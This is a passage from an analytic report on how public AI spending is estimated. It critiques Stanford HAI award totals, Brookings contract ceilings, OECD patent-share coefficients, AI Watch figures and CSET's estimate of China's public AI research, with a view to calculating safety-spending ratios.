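Text searches could also be used to estimate safety spending, but passing mentions are an even bigger problem there. Eticas found that 30.3 per cent of AI-related calls mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics. Applying that share to the €10 billion would give about €3 billion of safety spending. This method would count the whole budget of a call for traffic software as safety spending if the call included one sentence about drivers' privacy.

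## Totals built from grant and contract records

Award records list contracts as well as grants, so they cover much of what project databases leave out. The best-known totals built from them are in the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). The latest figures are in its policy chapter, *Policy and Governance* (2026), and the methods are in the appendix to the full *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*.

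### How Stanford HAI finds AI awards

Data on US grants come from USAspending, the government's public spending website. Data on contracts come from the Federal Procurement Data System and an academic dataset. The contract data also cover other transaction agreements, which agencies can write outside the usual purchasing rules, mostly for research and prototypes. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with OpenAI was one of these agreements.

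Stanford HAI uses Tenders Electronic Daily, the official journal of public purchasing, for the European Union, and adds several national procurement sites for the United Kingdom. It has no grant data for any European country.

The records have other gaps. The US Government Accountability Office found that 49 agencies had not reported to USAspending, leaving out more than $5 billion of net outlays in fiscal 2022. EU law requires publication only of contracts above certain values, but some countries also publish smaller ones, so coverage varies by country. Northern Ireland's data is missing because its procurement site doesn't offer bulk downloads.

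To decide which awards involve AI, the researchers take four steps:

1. They translate the European texts into English by machine.
2. They search every award for terms from an AI dictionary. It includes the core terms from the OECD's Fundstat study, plus others that word2vec found to be similar.
3. They use two language-analysis programs to estimate how likely it is that each match is really about an AI topic.
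4. They read every match that scores below 20 per cent, and every high-value tender whatever its score.

The last two steps handle passing mentions better than a plain keyword search. But the threshold is lenient, so an ordinary award that scores 25 per cent is added to the total without anyone reading it. Like the Fundstat search, the method also misses AI work described in terms it doesn't search for.

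US records list each commitment of money within an award, so Stanford HAI also has to decide which commitments to count. Suppose an agency gives a university $8 million for climate modelling in 2017, then adds $1 million for machine learning in 2023. Earlier editions counted the whole award after one AI match, which added $8 million to the 2017 total even though the project involved no AI work that year. Stanford HAI calls this effect "retroactive inflation", and agencies have been adding AI to old awards increasingly often. The 2026 edition counts only the money committed from the first AI match onwards, which is $1 million in this example.

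Agencies sometimes cancel part of an earlier commitment, which the records show as a negative amount. Stanford HAI drops any cancellation in the first year after the AI match, because it may well apply to money committed before the match. The new rule leaves out early money for projects that were about AI from the beginning but whose first entry had a vague description.

### The US results

The United States committed about $20.5 billion to AI awards between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Grants made up $15.9 billion of this, contracts $3.9 billion and other transaction agreements $650 million. More than half of the money came in 2023 and 2024. The 2024 total was about $5.9 billion, with $5.05 billion in grants, $690 million in contracts and $120 million in other transaction agreements.

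The Defense Department accounted for 74 per cent of the $810 million in contracts and other transaction agreements in 2024, followed by the Treasury with 7 per cent and Veterans Affairs with 5 per cent. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, accounted for 42 per cent of grants and NSF for 38 per cent, while the Defense Department accounted for only 2 per cent. Contracts alone therefore make US public spending on AI look mostly military, but defence made up about $0.7 billion, or 12 per cent, of the 2024 total across all three kinds of award.

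The accuracy of the grant figures is hard to judge. For 2024 they exceed the government's own crosscut, which put all federal AI research at $3.9 billion for that fiscal year. For 2019 they look too low. The running totals imply about $0.43 billion of AI grants from all agencies that year, but the Fundstat search, using some of the same terms, found $1.6 billion at NIH and NSF alone. Part of the gap probably arises because Fundstat counts a project's full funding. The Stanford figures imply that AI grants grew nearly twelvefold in five years, which I would not take at face value.

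The web summary of the chapter, also titled *Policy and Governance* (Stanford HAI, 2026), makes the total easy to misread. It describes a chart of cumulative US spending as "reaching over $20 billion in 2024", but that is the total since 2013, about three and a half times what agencies committed in 2024 alone. A $30 million safety programme would be 0.5 per cent of the 2024 commitments, but only 0.15 per cent of the cumulative total. The summary's description of the European chart likewise gives $3.66 billion "in 2024", when the amount for that year was about $1.25 billion.

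The summary also compares the $20.4 billion, which covers twelve years of public money, with $285.9 billion of US private investment "in 2025 alone". The twelve-year total is 7 per cent of the private figure, and the public total for 2024 is 2 per cent of it.

In another, smaller slip, Stanford HAI puts the three states with the most AI grants at less than 16 per cent of the total, but the amounts listed for California, Massachusetts and New York add up to $4.8 billion, or about 30 per cent.

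### What changed from the 2025 edition

A year earlier, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025) gave much higher US figures for nearly the same period. The table compares the two editions in billions of dollars. It leaves out other transaction agreements, because the 2025 edition has no separate figure for them.

| US awards | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants, 2013–23 | 19.7 | 10.8 | −45% |
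| Contracts, 2013–23 | 5.2 | 3.2 | −38% |
| Grants and contracts, 2013–22 | 19.7 | 9.4 | −52% |
| Grants and contracts, 2023 only | 5.3 | 4.7 | −12% |

The new counting rule explains this pattern well, because it excludes money committed before AI appeared in an award and so lowers the early totals most. The source of the contract data also changed, from USAspending to the procurement system and the academic dataset, and the published figures don't show how much of the fall came from that change.

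The revision affects safety ratios mainly in historical comparisons. A $30 million safety programme in 2023 rises from 0.56 to 0.64 per cent of the total. A ratio for the previous ten years would roughly double, with no change in safety spending.

The British figure, by contrast, rose. The 2025 edition listed $568 million of AI contracts for 2013 to 2023, and the 2026 edition implies about $1.14 billion for the same years. The 2026 appendix does not explain the increase. The 2025 edition adjusted amounts for differences in price levels, and the 2026 appendix describes no such step, but dropping this adjustment could hardly double a British total. A few large contracts that the earlier search missed could account for the increase.

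### Why the European total stands apart

European governments awarded about $3.7 billion of AI contracts between 2013 and 2024. The United Kingdom awarded $1.6 billion of this, Germany $505 million and France $320 million. In 2024 alone, the United Kingdom awarded $454 million and Germany $207 million.

Many of these amounts are contract ceilings. A framework agreement sets the terms and the maximum budget for purchases that public bodies may make later. A dynamic purchasing system is an open list of approved suppliers who compete for orders over time. Records of both typically give the maximum budget and often lack complete information on how long the arrangement lasts.

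Stanford HAI therefore presents Europe and the United States separately. The European total leaves out grants, which make up 78 per cent of the US total, and this makes Europe look too small. But it also counts contract ceilings, while the US total counts obligations, and this inflates Europe's figure. Comparing contracts alone removes only the first problem, so it gives very little indication of which of them buys more AI. On that basis, the two are almost level over the whole period, at $3.9 billion and $3.7 billion, and Europe is well ahead in 2024.

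The European total includes none of the research grants from the EU's research programmes. Eticas estimated that these programmes provide about €1.4 billion a year in AI funding.

The 2025 edition already warned against comparing countries, but still charted the "gap" between US and European contract spending, which it put at $250 million for 2023. Dropping that chart was an improvement. A $30 million safety programme would be 6.6 per cent of the British figure for 2024 and 0.5 per cent of the American one, mostly because the British figure is missing grants.

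### What the Brookings figure of $4.6 billion measures

Another widely cited number comes from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank that has published three studies of US federal AI contracts. The studies use records from Leadership Connect, a commercial data provider, and include contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. The first study found 663 contracts over five years, of which 504 had a dollar value.

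The $4.6 billion comes from the second study, *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024), which added contracts from the year to August 2023. It reported that funding obligated rose from $261 million to $675 million, and that the potential value of the awards, meaning their combined ceilings, rose from $355 million to $4.561 billion.

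The $4.6 billion is potential contract value, and very little of it was spending. Larson and colleagues attribute the jump to 226 new contracts capped at $15 million each and 25 capped at $30 million each. Those caps total $4.14 billion, about nine tenths of the $4.6 billion, and agencies had not yet obligated any money under these contracts. The researchers suspect that officials set the contracts at the highest value they had authority to sign and would decide later how much to use.

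Even the $675 million probably covers more than one year. The study counts 657 Defense Department contracts but only 489 new contracts across the whole government, so the later figures seem to be running totals. If so, agencies obligated about $414 million in the final year.

The OECD paper on AI investment cites the study differently. Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, describe "a $4.6 billion rise in AI R&D spending" between August 2022 and August 2023. This is wrong in three ways:

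- The amount is what agencies might spend, not what they spent.
- It is the level reached in 2023. The rise was $4.2 billion.
- The contracts are not limited to R&D. Nearly half of the potential value is in an industry category for information services.

The mistake is understandable, because Larson and colleagues themselves call the increase a sign of a new imperative in "government AI R&D". But TIME distinguished the potential value from the money the Defense Department had committed, which rose from $190 million to $557 million.

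The gap between obligated and potential value has grown since. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, examined 1,743 contracts from September 2023 to March 2026. They found $7.2 billion obligated and $91.8 billion of potential value, with 98.9 per cent of the potential value at the Defense Department. Potential value was 1.4 times the obligated amount in the first batch of contracts, almost 7 times in the second and nearly 13 times in the third. The growth in potential value therefore reflects how the Pentagon writes contracts more than how much AI it buys. Denford and colleagues also call the latest figures the "2026 budget", but those figures come from contract records covering two and a half years.

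### Other counts of the same contracts

Estimates that count only obligations also disagree. Deltek, which sells market research to government contractors, also uses the Federal Procurement Data System. Its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* reports a total of $5.6 billion for the three fiscal years, more than twice what Stanford HAI found for the same calendar years.

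| Source and measure | Period | Total ($ billion) | Yearly average ($ billion) | $30 million as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, obligations after an AI match | 2022–24 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 3.9% |
| Deltek, obligations | Fiscal 2022–24 | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.6% |
| Denford and colleagues, obligations | September 2023 – March 2026 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 1.1% |
| Denford and colleagues, potential value | September 2023 – March 2026 | 91.8 | 36 | 0.08% |

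The Stanford row includes other transaction agreements. None of the rows includes grants, so none is a complete denominator. The three counts of obligations differ by a factor of about three and a half, partly because the last one covers later years, when spending was higher. Using potential value instead of obligations raises the total by a further factor of nearly 13.

Deltek's own totals are hard to reconcile. An earlier analysis, described in ExecutiveGov's *Federal Agencies Spent $7.7B on AI in Past 3 Fiscal Years*, put spending at $7.7 billion for fiscal 2020 to 2022, with growth of 36 per cent. The later analysis also found growth, but its three-year total is $2.1 billion lower, so Deltek must have counted different things in the two analyses.

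At the low end, CSET, the Georgetown research centre, found 806 contracts since 2005 that explicitly mention AI or machine learning, worth $536 million in total. More than half of that money was from 2022. CSET considers the figure an undercount because it excludes purchases of analytic services in which AI is one component.

### Whether purchases belong in the total

The argument for including procurement is that governments help create AI by buying it. A police force that orders a facial recognition system gives a company revenue and a reason to improve software it can then sell elsewhere. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on Chinese facial recognition by some of the same economists, which found that government procurement played an important role in stimulating innovation.

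They also put Chinese government procurement of AI across all applications at $5.6 billion a year, about seven times what Stanford HAI found in US contracts and other transaction agreements for 2024. But the Chinese figure appears in a footnote without a year, source or method, so it could include cameras and installation work, or contract ceilings. It suggests little more than that Chinese procurement is large.

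Some contracts also pay for development directly. In the earlier Deltek analysis, R&D made up 60 per cent of federal AI contract obligations. Leaving out all contracts would therefore exclude a lot of research spending from the total.

The case against counting government purchases as research spending is clearest for the tax office's chatbot licences, where the government is paying to use a capability that already exists. The vendor may put some of the money into research, but it does the same with money from private customers, and nobody counts their subscriptions as research spending. Similarly, the national accounts guidance that Fonteneau and colleagues summarise treats the recurring data services an AI system needs as a running cost.

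The evidence on innovation doesn't overcome this objection. A purchase can stimulate research even if not all of the money is spent on research, just as a new regulation can do so without costing the government anything.

Which spending to count depends on what the safety ratio compares. If it compares research on safety with research on capabilities, the denominator should include contracts to develop AI but not purchases of finished products. If it compares safety work with everything a government does with AI, the denominator should include those purchases, and the numerator should include safety purchases, such as outside testing of a chatbot before a ministry starts using it. Both ratios should exclude contract ceilings.

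The first version is hard to calculate from award records. In the first Brookings study, more than 95 per cent of the spending fell under "professional, scientific, and technical services", a category that covers research laboratories as well as consultants. An analyst would have to read the contracts or use a rough share such as Deltek's.

The choice of which awards to count has made little difference for the United States so far. With Stanford HAI's figures for 2024, a $30 million safety programme is 0.59 per cent of grants alone, 0.54 per cent of a total that adds other transaction agreements and 60 per cent of contracts, and 0.51 per cent of the total with everything included. The choice matters far more in Europe, because Stanford's figures there include only contracts.

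The Pentagon has requested $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027. If Congress approves the request and the Pentagon commits all of it, that programme alone would be worth more than five times all the AI contracts and other transaction agreements that Stanford HAI found for 2024. Adding it to the 2024 US total would cut the share of a $30 million safety programme from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent.

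## Estimates from national accounts and patent shares

Award records include only grants and contracts. They leave out the salaries of a city council's own programmers, for example, which the council pays through its payroll. In September 2025 the OECD and the European Commission published an estimate meant to cover such spending too. Fonteneau and colleagues worked top-down, mostly using national accounts, and put AI investment in the 27 EU countries at €257 billion for 2023, of which €69 billion was public.

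### How the calculation works

The method covers ten spending items. For each item, the researchers multiply a country's total spending *E* by an AI intensity coefficient *c*, then add up the results:

AI investment = *E*₁ × *c*₁ + *E*₂ × *c*₂ + … + *E*₁₀ × *c*₁₀

Nobody records how much of each item goes to AI, so every coefficient is AI's share of something easier to count:

- For computer hardware, telecommunications equipment, and software and databases, it is the number of AI patents divided by the number of patents in information and communication technology (ICT).
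- For staff training, brand, design and organisational capital (an organisation's knowledge of how to run itself), it is AI patents divided by all patents.
- For R&D, it is the average of AI's share of all patents and AI's share of all scientific publications.
- For the pay of ICT specialists, it is an estimate of the share who specialise in AI.
- For the pay of university teachers, it is the share of degree programmes that are about AI.

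AI made up 2.5 per cent of Germany's patents and 15.1 per cent of its publications, for example, which average 8.8 per cent. The published result of €10.8 billion is 8.8 per cent of Germany's total R&D investment, which must therefore have been about €123 billion.

The patent share alone would have given an estimate of about €3 billion, and the publication share alone about €19 billion. Using both makes sense because many AI methods can't be patented and researchers publish them instead. But there is no particular reason to weight them equally, and the result depends heavily on the weights.

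Using patents to estimate purchases assumes that what organisations buy resembles what is on sale, and that what is on sale resembles what inventors patent. If 15 per cent of software patents involve AI, the method treats 15 per cent of software spending as AI spending. This probably overstates AI's share, because patents cover new inventions, while much of the software sold in any year is an updated version of an older product.

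For each country, the method also applies a single coefficient per item to both public and private spending, so it assigns the same AI share to a ministry's software as to a technology company's. If governments adopt AI more slowly than companies, the public total is too high even if the national total is right.

### What is in the €69 billion

Fonteneau and colleagues give the public part of each item as a percentage of the EU total. The table converts those percentages into euros.

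| Item | Public AI investment, EU, 2023 (€ billion) | Share of public total |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of ICT specialists | 48.5 | 70% |
| Software and databases | 7.9 | 12% |
| R&D | 5.4 | 8% |
| Computer hardware | 2.7 | 4% |
| Telecommunications equipment | 1.2 | 2% |
| Organisational capital | 1.2 | 2% |
| Staff training | 1.1 | 2% |
| Design | 0.4 | 1% |
| Brand | 0.3 | Under 1% |
| Pay of university teachers | 0.3 | Under 1% |

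Most of the €69 billion is therefore salaries, and only a small part is research. A hypothetical safety budget of €20 million would be 0.03 per cent of the public total and 0.4 per cent of the R&D within it.

"Public" also has an unusual meaning here. It covers public administration and defence, education, and health and social work, and all other industries count as private. The split therefore depends on which industry makes the investment, not on who funds it. For example, a private hospital that buys diagnostic software adds to public AI investment, but a government grant to a robotics company does not.

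The method can also count state-funded research institutes as private. It comes from Nepelski and Sobolewski's *Estimating investments in General Purpose Technologies* (2020), which notes that the scientific research industry contains both public and private bodies. The data on individual assets were not detailed enough to separate them, so the paper counts the whole industry as private and warns that this slightly understates the public share.

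For some countries, Fonteneau and colleagues estimated part of the public-private split from other countries' data. Germany does not publish the public share of its spending on computer hardware or telecommunications equipment, so they used the average ratio from Austria and Sweden. For Poland, they used ratios from Czechia and Slovakia.

### The pay of ICT specialists

The largest item in the public total, the AI-related pay of ICT specialists, is also the hardest to believe. The method yields €48.5 billion for the three public industries and €52.8 billion for the rest of the economy. If pay levels are similar, nearly half of Europe's ICT specialists would have to work in government, schools and hospitals for these figures to be right. Pay levels do seem similar. According to Eunews, a news site, Eurostat put average labour costs at €32.4 an hour in the non-business economy, excluding public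 administration, and €31.8 in services.

Other evidence suggests that the public share is much smaller. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, found that 52 per cent of ICT technicians worked in the ICT sector in 2021. Technicians are only one kind of ICT specialist, but if the others are spread similarly, the larger share would require almost every specialist outside the ICT sector to work in one of the three public industries, leaving hardly any in banks, factories and shops.

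The error, if it is one, probably comes from the headcount. The method uses Eurostat's *Employed ICT specialists by educational attainment level*, which breaks specialists down by country and education but not by industry. Nepelski and Sobolewski took the industry split from a labour survey. Fonteneau and colleagues considered that survey and rejected it, but they do not explain how they divided the specialists instead. They describe multiplying the labour cost per worker in each sector by the number of ICT specialists. If they used the full national headcount for both sectors, they counted every specialist twice, which would produce a nearly even split like the one they report.

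The correction could be large. If the three public industries actually employ 15 per cent of ICT specialists and the combined pay figure is right, the public total falls from €69 billion to about €36 billion. If the method also counted every specialist twice, the total falls to about €28 billion. The 15 per cent is only an illustration, but it shows how much the headline figure depends on a step that the paper does not fully describe.

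Software investment and salaries may also overlap. When an organisation writes software for its own use, the national accounts usually base its value on the pay of the people who wrote it. A ministry programmer who earns €60,000 and spends half the year building a new system adds €30,000 to software investment. The OECD method takes an AI share of that €30,000 and also of the full €60,000 salary. Fonteneau and colleagues do not describe any adjustment for this.

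They count whole salaries because, in their view, AI is still so new that all the time specialists spend on it may count as investment. Official statistics treat only part of a specialist's time as investment, using proportions that come from mature technology. The argument for counting all of it is reasonable for people who set up a new system, but weaker for those who keep an existing one running.

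### Where the coefficients fail

Lithuania's AI share of ICT patents is 133 per cent, which is possible because the researchers identify AI and ICT patents with separate rules, so an AI patent does not have to be an ICT patent. The method puts Lithuania's AI investment in software and databases at €1.74 billion, which is more than the country's entire spending on software and databases of about €1.30 billion (€1.74 billion divided by 1.33).

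The cause is probably a tiny number of patents. A ratio of 1.33 could come from four AI patents and three ICT patents. Several other small countries also have ratios that are simple fractions, with a half for Croatia, a third for Bulgaria and Malta, and a quarter for Latvia. With so few patents, one application can change a country's estimated AI investment by hundreds of millions of euros.

Slovenia has the opposite problem. It had no AI patents in the reference year, and its estimated share of AI specialists is also zero, so eight of its ten items are zero. Its total is €69 million, almost all of it from R&D, where the publication share still contributes. Lithuania's total is €3.85 billion, about 55 times as much, although its population is less than 1.5 times as large.

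The share of AI specialists has a different weakness, because it is based on university places rather than jobs. No country-level data existed on how many ICT specialists work on AI, so Fonteneau and colleagues divided the number of places on university programmes with AI content in 2020–21 by the number of ICT specialists with a degree. A country with 100,000 such specialists and 20,000 places would get a share of 20 per cent, even if none of the graduates went on to work in AI. Romania's share is 57 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of its €3.8 billion total.

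The data on places cover only programmes taught fully or partly in English. The European Commission's notes on *S7*, a closely related indicator, call the effect of this restriction limited but not negligible. The Commission found no bachelor's places with AI content in Slovenia, but the data would have missed any course taught only in Slovene. The programme share used for university teachers also relies on English-taught courses, and it assumes that every university in the world offers 200 courses.

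Large countries have more patents, so their coefficients are steadier, but the spending totals can still mislead. France's AI investment in software and databases is €18.9 billion, three times Germany's €6.1 billion. Fonteneau and colleagues explain France's figure by its thriving AI start-ups. But the two countries' coefficients are almost the same, at 20.7 per cent for France and 20.5 per cent for Germany. Nearly all of the difference comes from total software spending, which is about €91 billion in the French accounts and about €30 billion in the German accounts. Start-ups may contribute to that gap, but the gap is not specific to AI.

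Ireland ranks first in AI investment per person, at more than €1,600. Half of that investment is R&D, and multinational firms inflate the R&D figure in Ireland's national accounts.

### Why the robustness checks say little about the level

Fonteneau and colleagues tested their result in two ways. First they replaced some of the coefficients. For software and equipment, for example, they averaged the patent share with the share of AI specialists. This lowered the EU total by 6 per cent, to €242 billion.

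The EU figure changes little, but the figures for some countries and types of investment change a lot. Romania's total rises by 77 per cent, and Lithuania's and Greece's each fall by more than a third. Italy overtakes the Netherlands for third place. Investment in staff training triples, and investment in software and databases falls by 16 per cent.

More importantly, the test did not change the coefficients for ICT specialists, university teachers or R&D. Those three items make up 53 per cent of the EU total and 79 per cent of the public total, so the public figure could hardly have changed much, whatever the new coefficients were.

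The second test produced the range of €220 billion to €294 billion. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each coefficient across countries, then multiplied the coefficient by one plus that number for the high estimate and by one minus that number for the low one.

Multiplying the average coefficient by one plus or minus the standard deviation gives a far narrower range than the spread in the data. AI's share of ICT patents averages 0.28 across the EU countries, with a standard deviation of about 0.27. Going one standard deviation either way would therefore take the average coefficient from nearly zero to about double. The multiplication changes it by only about a quarter, which is consistent with the range of 25 per cent either way that Fonteneau and colleagues report for data and equipment.

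The range for R&D is only a few per cent, even though the two shares used to calculate Germany's coefficient differ by a factor of six. Slovenia has the least evidence of any country, but its estimate appears the most certain, with the narrowest range (2.4 per cent). This is because most of its coefficients are zero and stay zero whatever they are multiplied by.

Fonteneau and colleagues conclude that the similarity between the versions suggests the baseline is meaningful. But all the versions start from the same spending totals, and none uses a direct measurement of AI spending. If AI's share of software purchases were a tenth of its share of ICT patents, the software estimate would be ten times too high in the baseline and at both ends of the range, and the three figures would still agree. A better test would be to survey a few hundred public bodies and companies about their AI spending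 and compare the answers with the coefficients.

The researchers acknowledge much of this. They call their results broad estimates and say that spending may not follow patents one for one, which could greatly affect the results.

### The same ten items gave €16 billion for 2020

The Commission already had an estimate made with almost the same method and the same ten items, from the AI Watch project it ran with its Joint Research Centre (JRC). In *AI Watch*, Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022) put EU investment in AI at €12.7 billion to €16 billion for 2020. The public sector accounted for €5.2 billion of the higher figure, or about a third, including about €1 billion of R&D.

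The OECD's total for 2023 is 16 times AI Watch's higher figure for 2020. Some of the difference must be real growth, but AI Watch expected much less growth than that. Evas and colleagues projected that investment would pass €30 billion by 2025 if it kept growing at a similar rate.

The two methods can also be compared for 2019. JRC's *AI Watch* report put that year's total for all ten items at €7.9 billion to €9 billion. Fonteneau and colleagues found that AI R&D grew by 12.7 per cent between 2019 and 2023, which implies about €30 billion for 2019. Their figure for R&D alone is more than three times the *AI Watch* total.

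Most of the gap comes from the coefficients. The table shows the averages across EU countries. For each kind of patent share, AI Watch used the same worldwide figure for every country.

| AI's share of | AI Watch, for 2020 | OECD, for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ICT patents | 1.3% | 27.9% |
| All patents | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| ICT specialists | 1.1% | 15.6% |
| University programmes | 2.7% | 0.4% |

AI Watch also used patents by country in its R&D estimate, where the average share was 1.4 per cent.

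Estimates of AI spending on software depend heavily on the coefficients used. AI Watch's figures imply total EU spending on software and databases of roughly €250 billion in 2020, and the OECD's country figures imply about €315 billion in 2023, about a quarter more. The estimated AI part rose from a little over €3 billion to €67 billion. AI Watch's coefficient, applied to the 2023 total, would have given about €4 billion.

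Some of the change in the coefficients is justified. AI Watch averaged patents from 2010 to 2018 for its high estimate and from 2000 to 2018 for its low one, so it included many years in which AI patents were rare. It found AI patents by searching for dictionary terms, while the OECD combined keywords with patent classes. AI Watch also avoided the strange results for Lithuania and Slovenia by using worldwide shares, but this required assuming that every country buys the same mix of technology.

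The specialist share changed for a less convincing reason. AI Watch estimated it from graduates in AI-related ICT subjects over 2015–2017, while the OECD used university places. Fewer students graduate than there are places, and a programme with AI content may teach very little AI.

One item, university teachers' pay, moved the other way, falling from about €1.9 billion in AI Watch's estimate to €0.3 billion in the OECD's. The difference must come from how the two teams counted degree programmes, since European universities surely did not cut their teaching of AI by more than 80 per cent in those three years.

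The difference matters for policy because, according to the OECD, the EU aims for public and private AI investment of at least €20 billion a year by 2030. AI Watch estimated that the EU had reached 64 to 80 per cent of that target in 2020. Based on the new figures, the OECD describes the target as "largely met" in 2023, although the estimate of €257 billion is almost 13 times the target.

Fonteneau and colleagues estimate that AI investment in data and equipment alone was already about €20 billion in 2015. By their new method, the EU had met its €20 billion target before setting it in 2018, so the Commission can't have based the target on this measure.

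### The comparison with other countries

Fonteneau and colleagues also estimated AI investment in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only for R&D and for data and equipment. They give a total and a public share for R&D, and multiplying the two gives public AI R&D spending. The last column shows AI Watch's figures for 2020. All amounts are in billions of euros.

| | AI R&D, 2023 | Public share | Public AI R&D, 2023 | Public AI R&D, 2020 (AI Watch) |
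|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89.8 | 26% | 23.4 | 2.2 |
| EU | 33.4 | 16% | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.0 | 43% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Canada | 2.6 | 46% | 1.2 | – |
| Japan | 10.5 | 11% | 1.2 | – |

The British figure is uncertain because the paper gives total British AI R&D as €4.98 billion in its tables but approximately €10 billion in its text. The OECD repeats the higher figure on its website. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because the listed British items add up to the paper's British total only if AI R&D is €4.98 billion. The higher figure would double British public AI R&D to about €4.3 billion.

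AI Watch has a similar slip. Evas and colleagues write that the public sector accounted for 77 per cent of British AI investment, but their table shows that 77 per cent was private and 23 per cent public.

The American figure of €23 billion is more than seven times the $3.1 billion that US agencies reported for their own AI research in fiscal 2023. The definition of "public" may matter more in the United States than in Europe, because many leading American research universities and hospitals are private. The method would count their research as public even when a company or a donor paid for it, and would leave out government grants for research inside companies, so the total could be too high or too low.

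Fonteneau and colleagues argue that countries' relative positions are fairly stable even if the amounts are not. Between the two estimates, however, American public AI R&D went from a little over twice the EU's to more than four times, and Britain's went from a fifth of the EU's to two fifths. Real changes in spending over the three years between the estimates could explain part of this, and so could patent rules, which Fonteneau and colleagues note differ more between Europe and other countries than within Europe.

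### The case for a broad definition

Fonteneau and colleagues expect readers to find their estimates high, and defend them by comparing AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Most of the benefit of electric motors came from the factories that used them, and owners had to redesign those factories first. Similarly, a hospital that buys an AI system for reading scans may also have to train its staff, clean up its records and reorganise its radiology department. Counting only the software would leave out most of the cost of adoption.

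This is a good reason to include training and reorganisation, but it doesn't justify the size of the total. AI Watch included the same ten items for the same reason, and its figure was one sixteenth as large. The researchers also say they define AI broadly, which explains some of the difference. But even under a broad definition, it is hard to believe that a fifth of French software investment went to AI in 2023.

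The broad definition also makes a safety ratio harder to calculate, because the numerator would have to include the salaries of staff who check AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and no government publishes that figure. Public R&D, at €5.4 billion, is easier to match with safety research, although that estimate still depends on the average of patents and publications.

The total may be too low in some respects. It leaves out energy, which data centres use a lot of. Fonteneau and colleagues also warn that it may miss AI services that companies import, and a government's chatbot subscriptions would mostly count as running costs rather than investment.

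The European Commission (2026) nonetheless announced in May that its planned AI Observatory, which will monitor AI across the economy, would use this method to assess public and private investment. The older AI Watch dashboards are still online, but the Commission warns that it has not updated their data since 2020.

The OECD has not yet published estimates for 2024 or 2025, and no detailed public critique of its method seems to have appeared. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) takes a different approach to the national accounts, starting from how companies produce AI and emphasising the role of data centres in US investment. Statisticians can observe data centre construction and processor purchases much more directly than AI spending inferred from patents. But this approach would provide little information about the salaries that make up most of the OECD's public total.

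## Estimating China's public AI research from partial data

China's finance ministry reports government spending on science and technology under broad headings, none of which is AI. Researchers have to infer spending on public AI research from the few programmes that publish more detail, and much of their work responds to a figure given in a speech.

### The $70 billion claim

In July 2018 Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, then in charge of intelligence on the US Air Force staff, told an audience that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017. Jamieson expected the total to reach "at least $70 billion by 2020" and invited the audience to compare it with American spending (Pawlyk 2018, *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence*).

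Jamieson did not say that the money was public or that it was for research, and the method behind the figure is unpublished. "Total spending on AI systems" could include a shopping centre's face-recognition cameras. Commentators nevertheless used the number as if it measured government research. In 2019 an opinion article in The Hill compared this forecast for all of China with the $4 billion that one US department, the Pentagon, reportedly planned for AI research in fiscal 2020. According to MIT Technology Review, the number helped spread a fear in Washington that the United States was losing an AI arms race.

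The American figure was also uncertain. Pawlyk put the Pentagon's AI spending at hundreds of millions of dollars, then cited an estimate by the research firm Govini that AI accounted for about a third of the $7.4 billion the Pentagon spent on emerging technologies in fiscal 2017. That would be about $2.4 billion.

The $70 billion can't have been public research, because China's finance ministry reported only $63.3 billion of R&D spending across all fields for 2018.

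### Rebuilding the estimate for 2018

Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, made a provisional estimate for CSET. It is a top-down estimate, but its AI intensity coefficients come from counting projects in two Chinese funding programmes instead of counting patents. They converted yuan at 6.9 to the dollar and worked in four steps:

1. They started with the 832.7 billion yuan that the ministry reported for science and technology in 2018, including local government spending. Three headings correspond to R&D: basic research, applied research and experimental development. Together these come to 436.7 billion yuan.
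2. For basic research, they took AI's share from the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's largest funder of such work. A keyword search found 1,268 AI grants, worth 3.1 per cent of the grant money in the database. The foundation's own figures for its main programme put AI at 1.2 per cent, or 3.2 per cent with automation. They settled on 1 to 3 per cent.
3. For applied research and experimental development, they used the National Key R&D Programmes, which invite proposals for specific technical projects. They judged that between 22 and 85 of 594 sub-projects involved AI, and settled on 3 to 10 per cent of the money.
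4. For defence, they looked at what the ministry leaves unexplained. Its individual lines add up to 523.9 billion yuan, which is 308.8 billion short of the total. They treated the whole gap as military and assumed that 60 per cent of it was R&D, a proportion from an earlier study of 2011 spending. They had no evidence that the armed forces favour AI more or less than civilian agencies do, so they applied a similar share of 1 to 10 per cent.

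| Part | Total R&D (billion yuan) | AI share | AI R&D (billion yuan) | AI R&D ($ billion) | Certainty, according to Acharya and Arnold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 | 0.09–0.29 | Low to moderate |
| Applied research and experimental development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 | 1.6–5.4 | Low |
| Defence | 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 | 0.3–2.7 | Very low |
| Total | | | 13.5–57.5 | 2.0–8.4 | Very low |

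The total excludes guidance funds, which Acharya and Arnold estimated separately.

They ask readers to treat the table's figures only as orders of magnitude. They have low to moderate confidence that China spent a few billion dollars on public AI research in 2018, and moderate to high confidence that it did not spend tens of billions. They can be much more confident in the second conclusion because it requires so little precision. For civilian AI research to reach $20 billion, AI would have to account for almost a third of the R&D spending the ministry reported. Even the most generous count of sub-projects put AI's share at only 14 per cent.

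The AI shares are much less certain than the spending totals. China's statistics bureau also publishes a figure for government R&D, which differed from the total used here by about 13 per cent in 2017, the last year for which both were available.

### Where the range comes from

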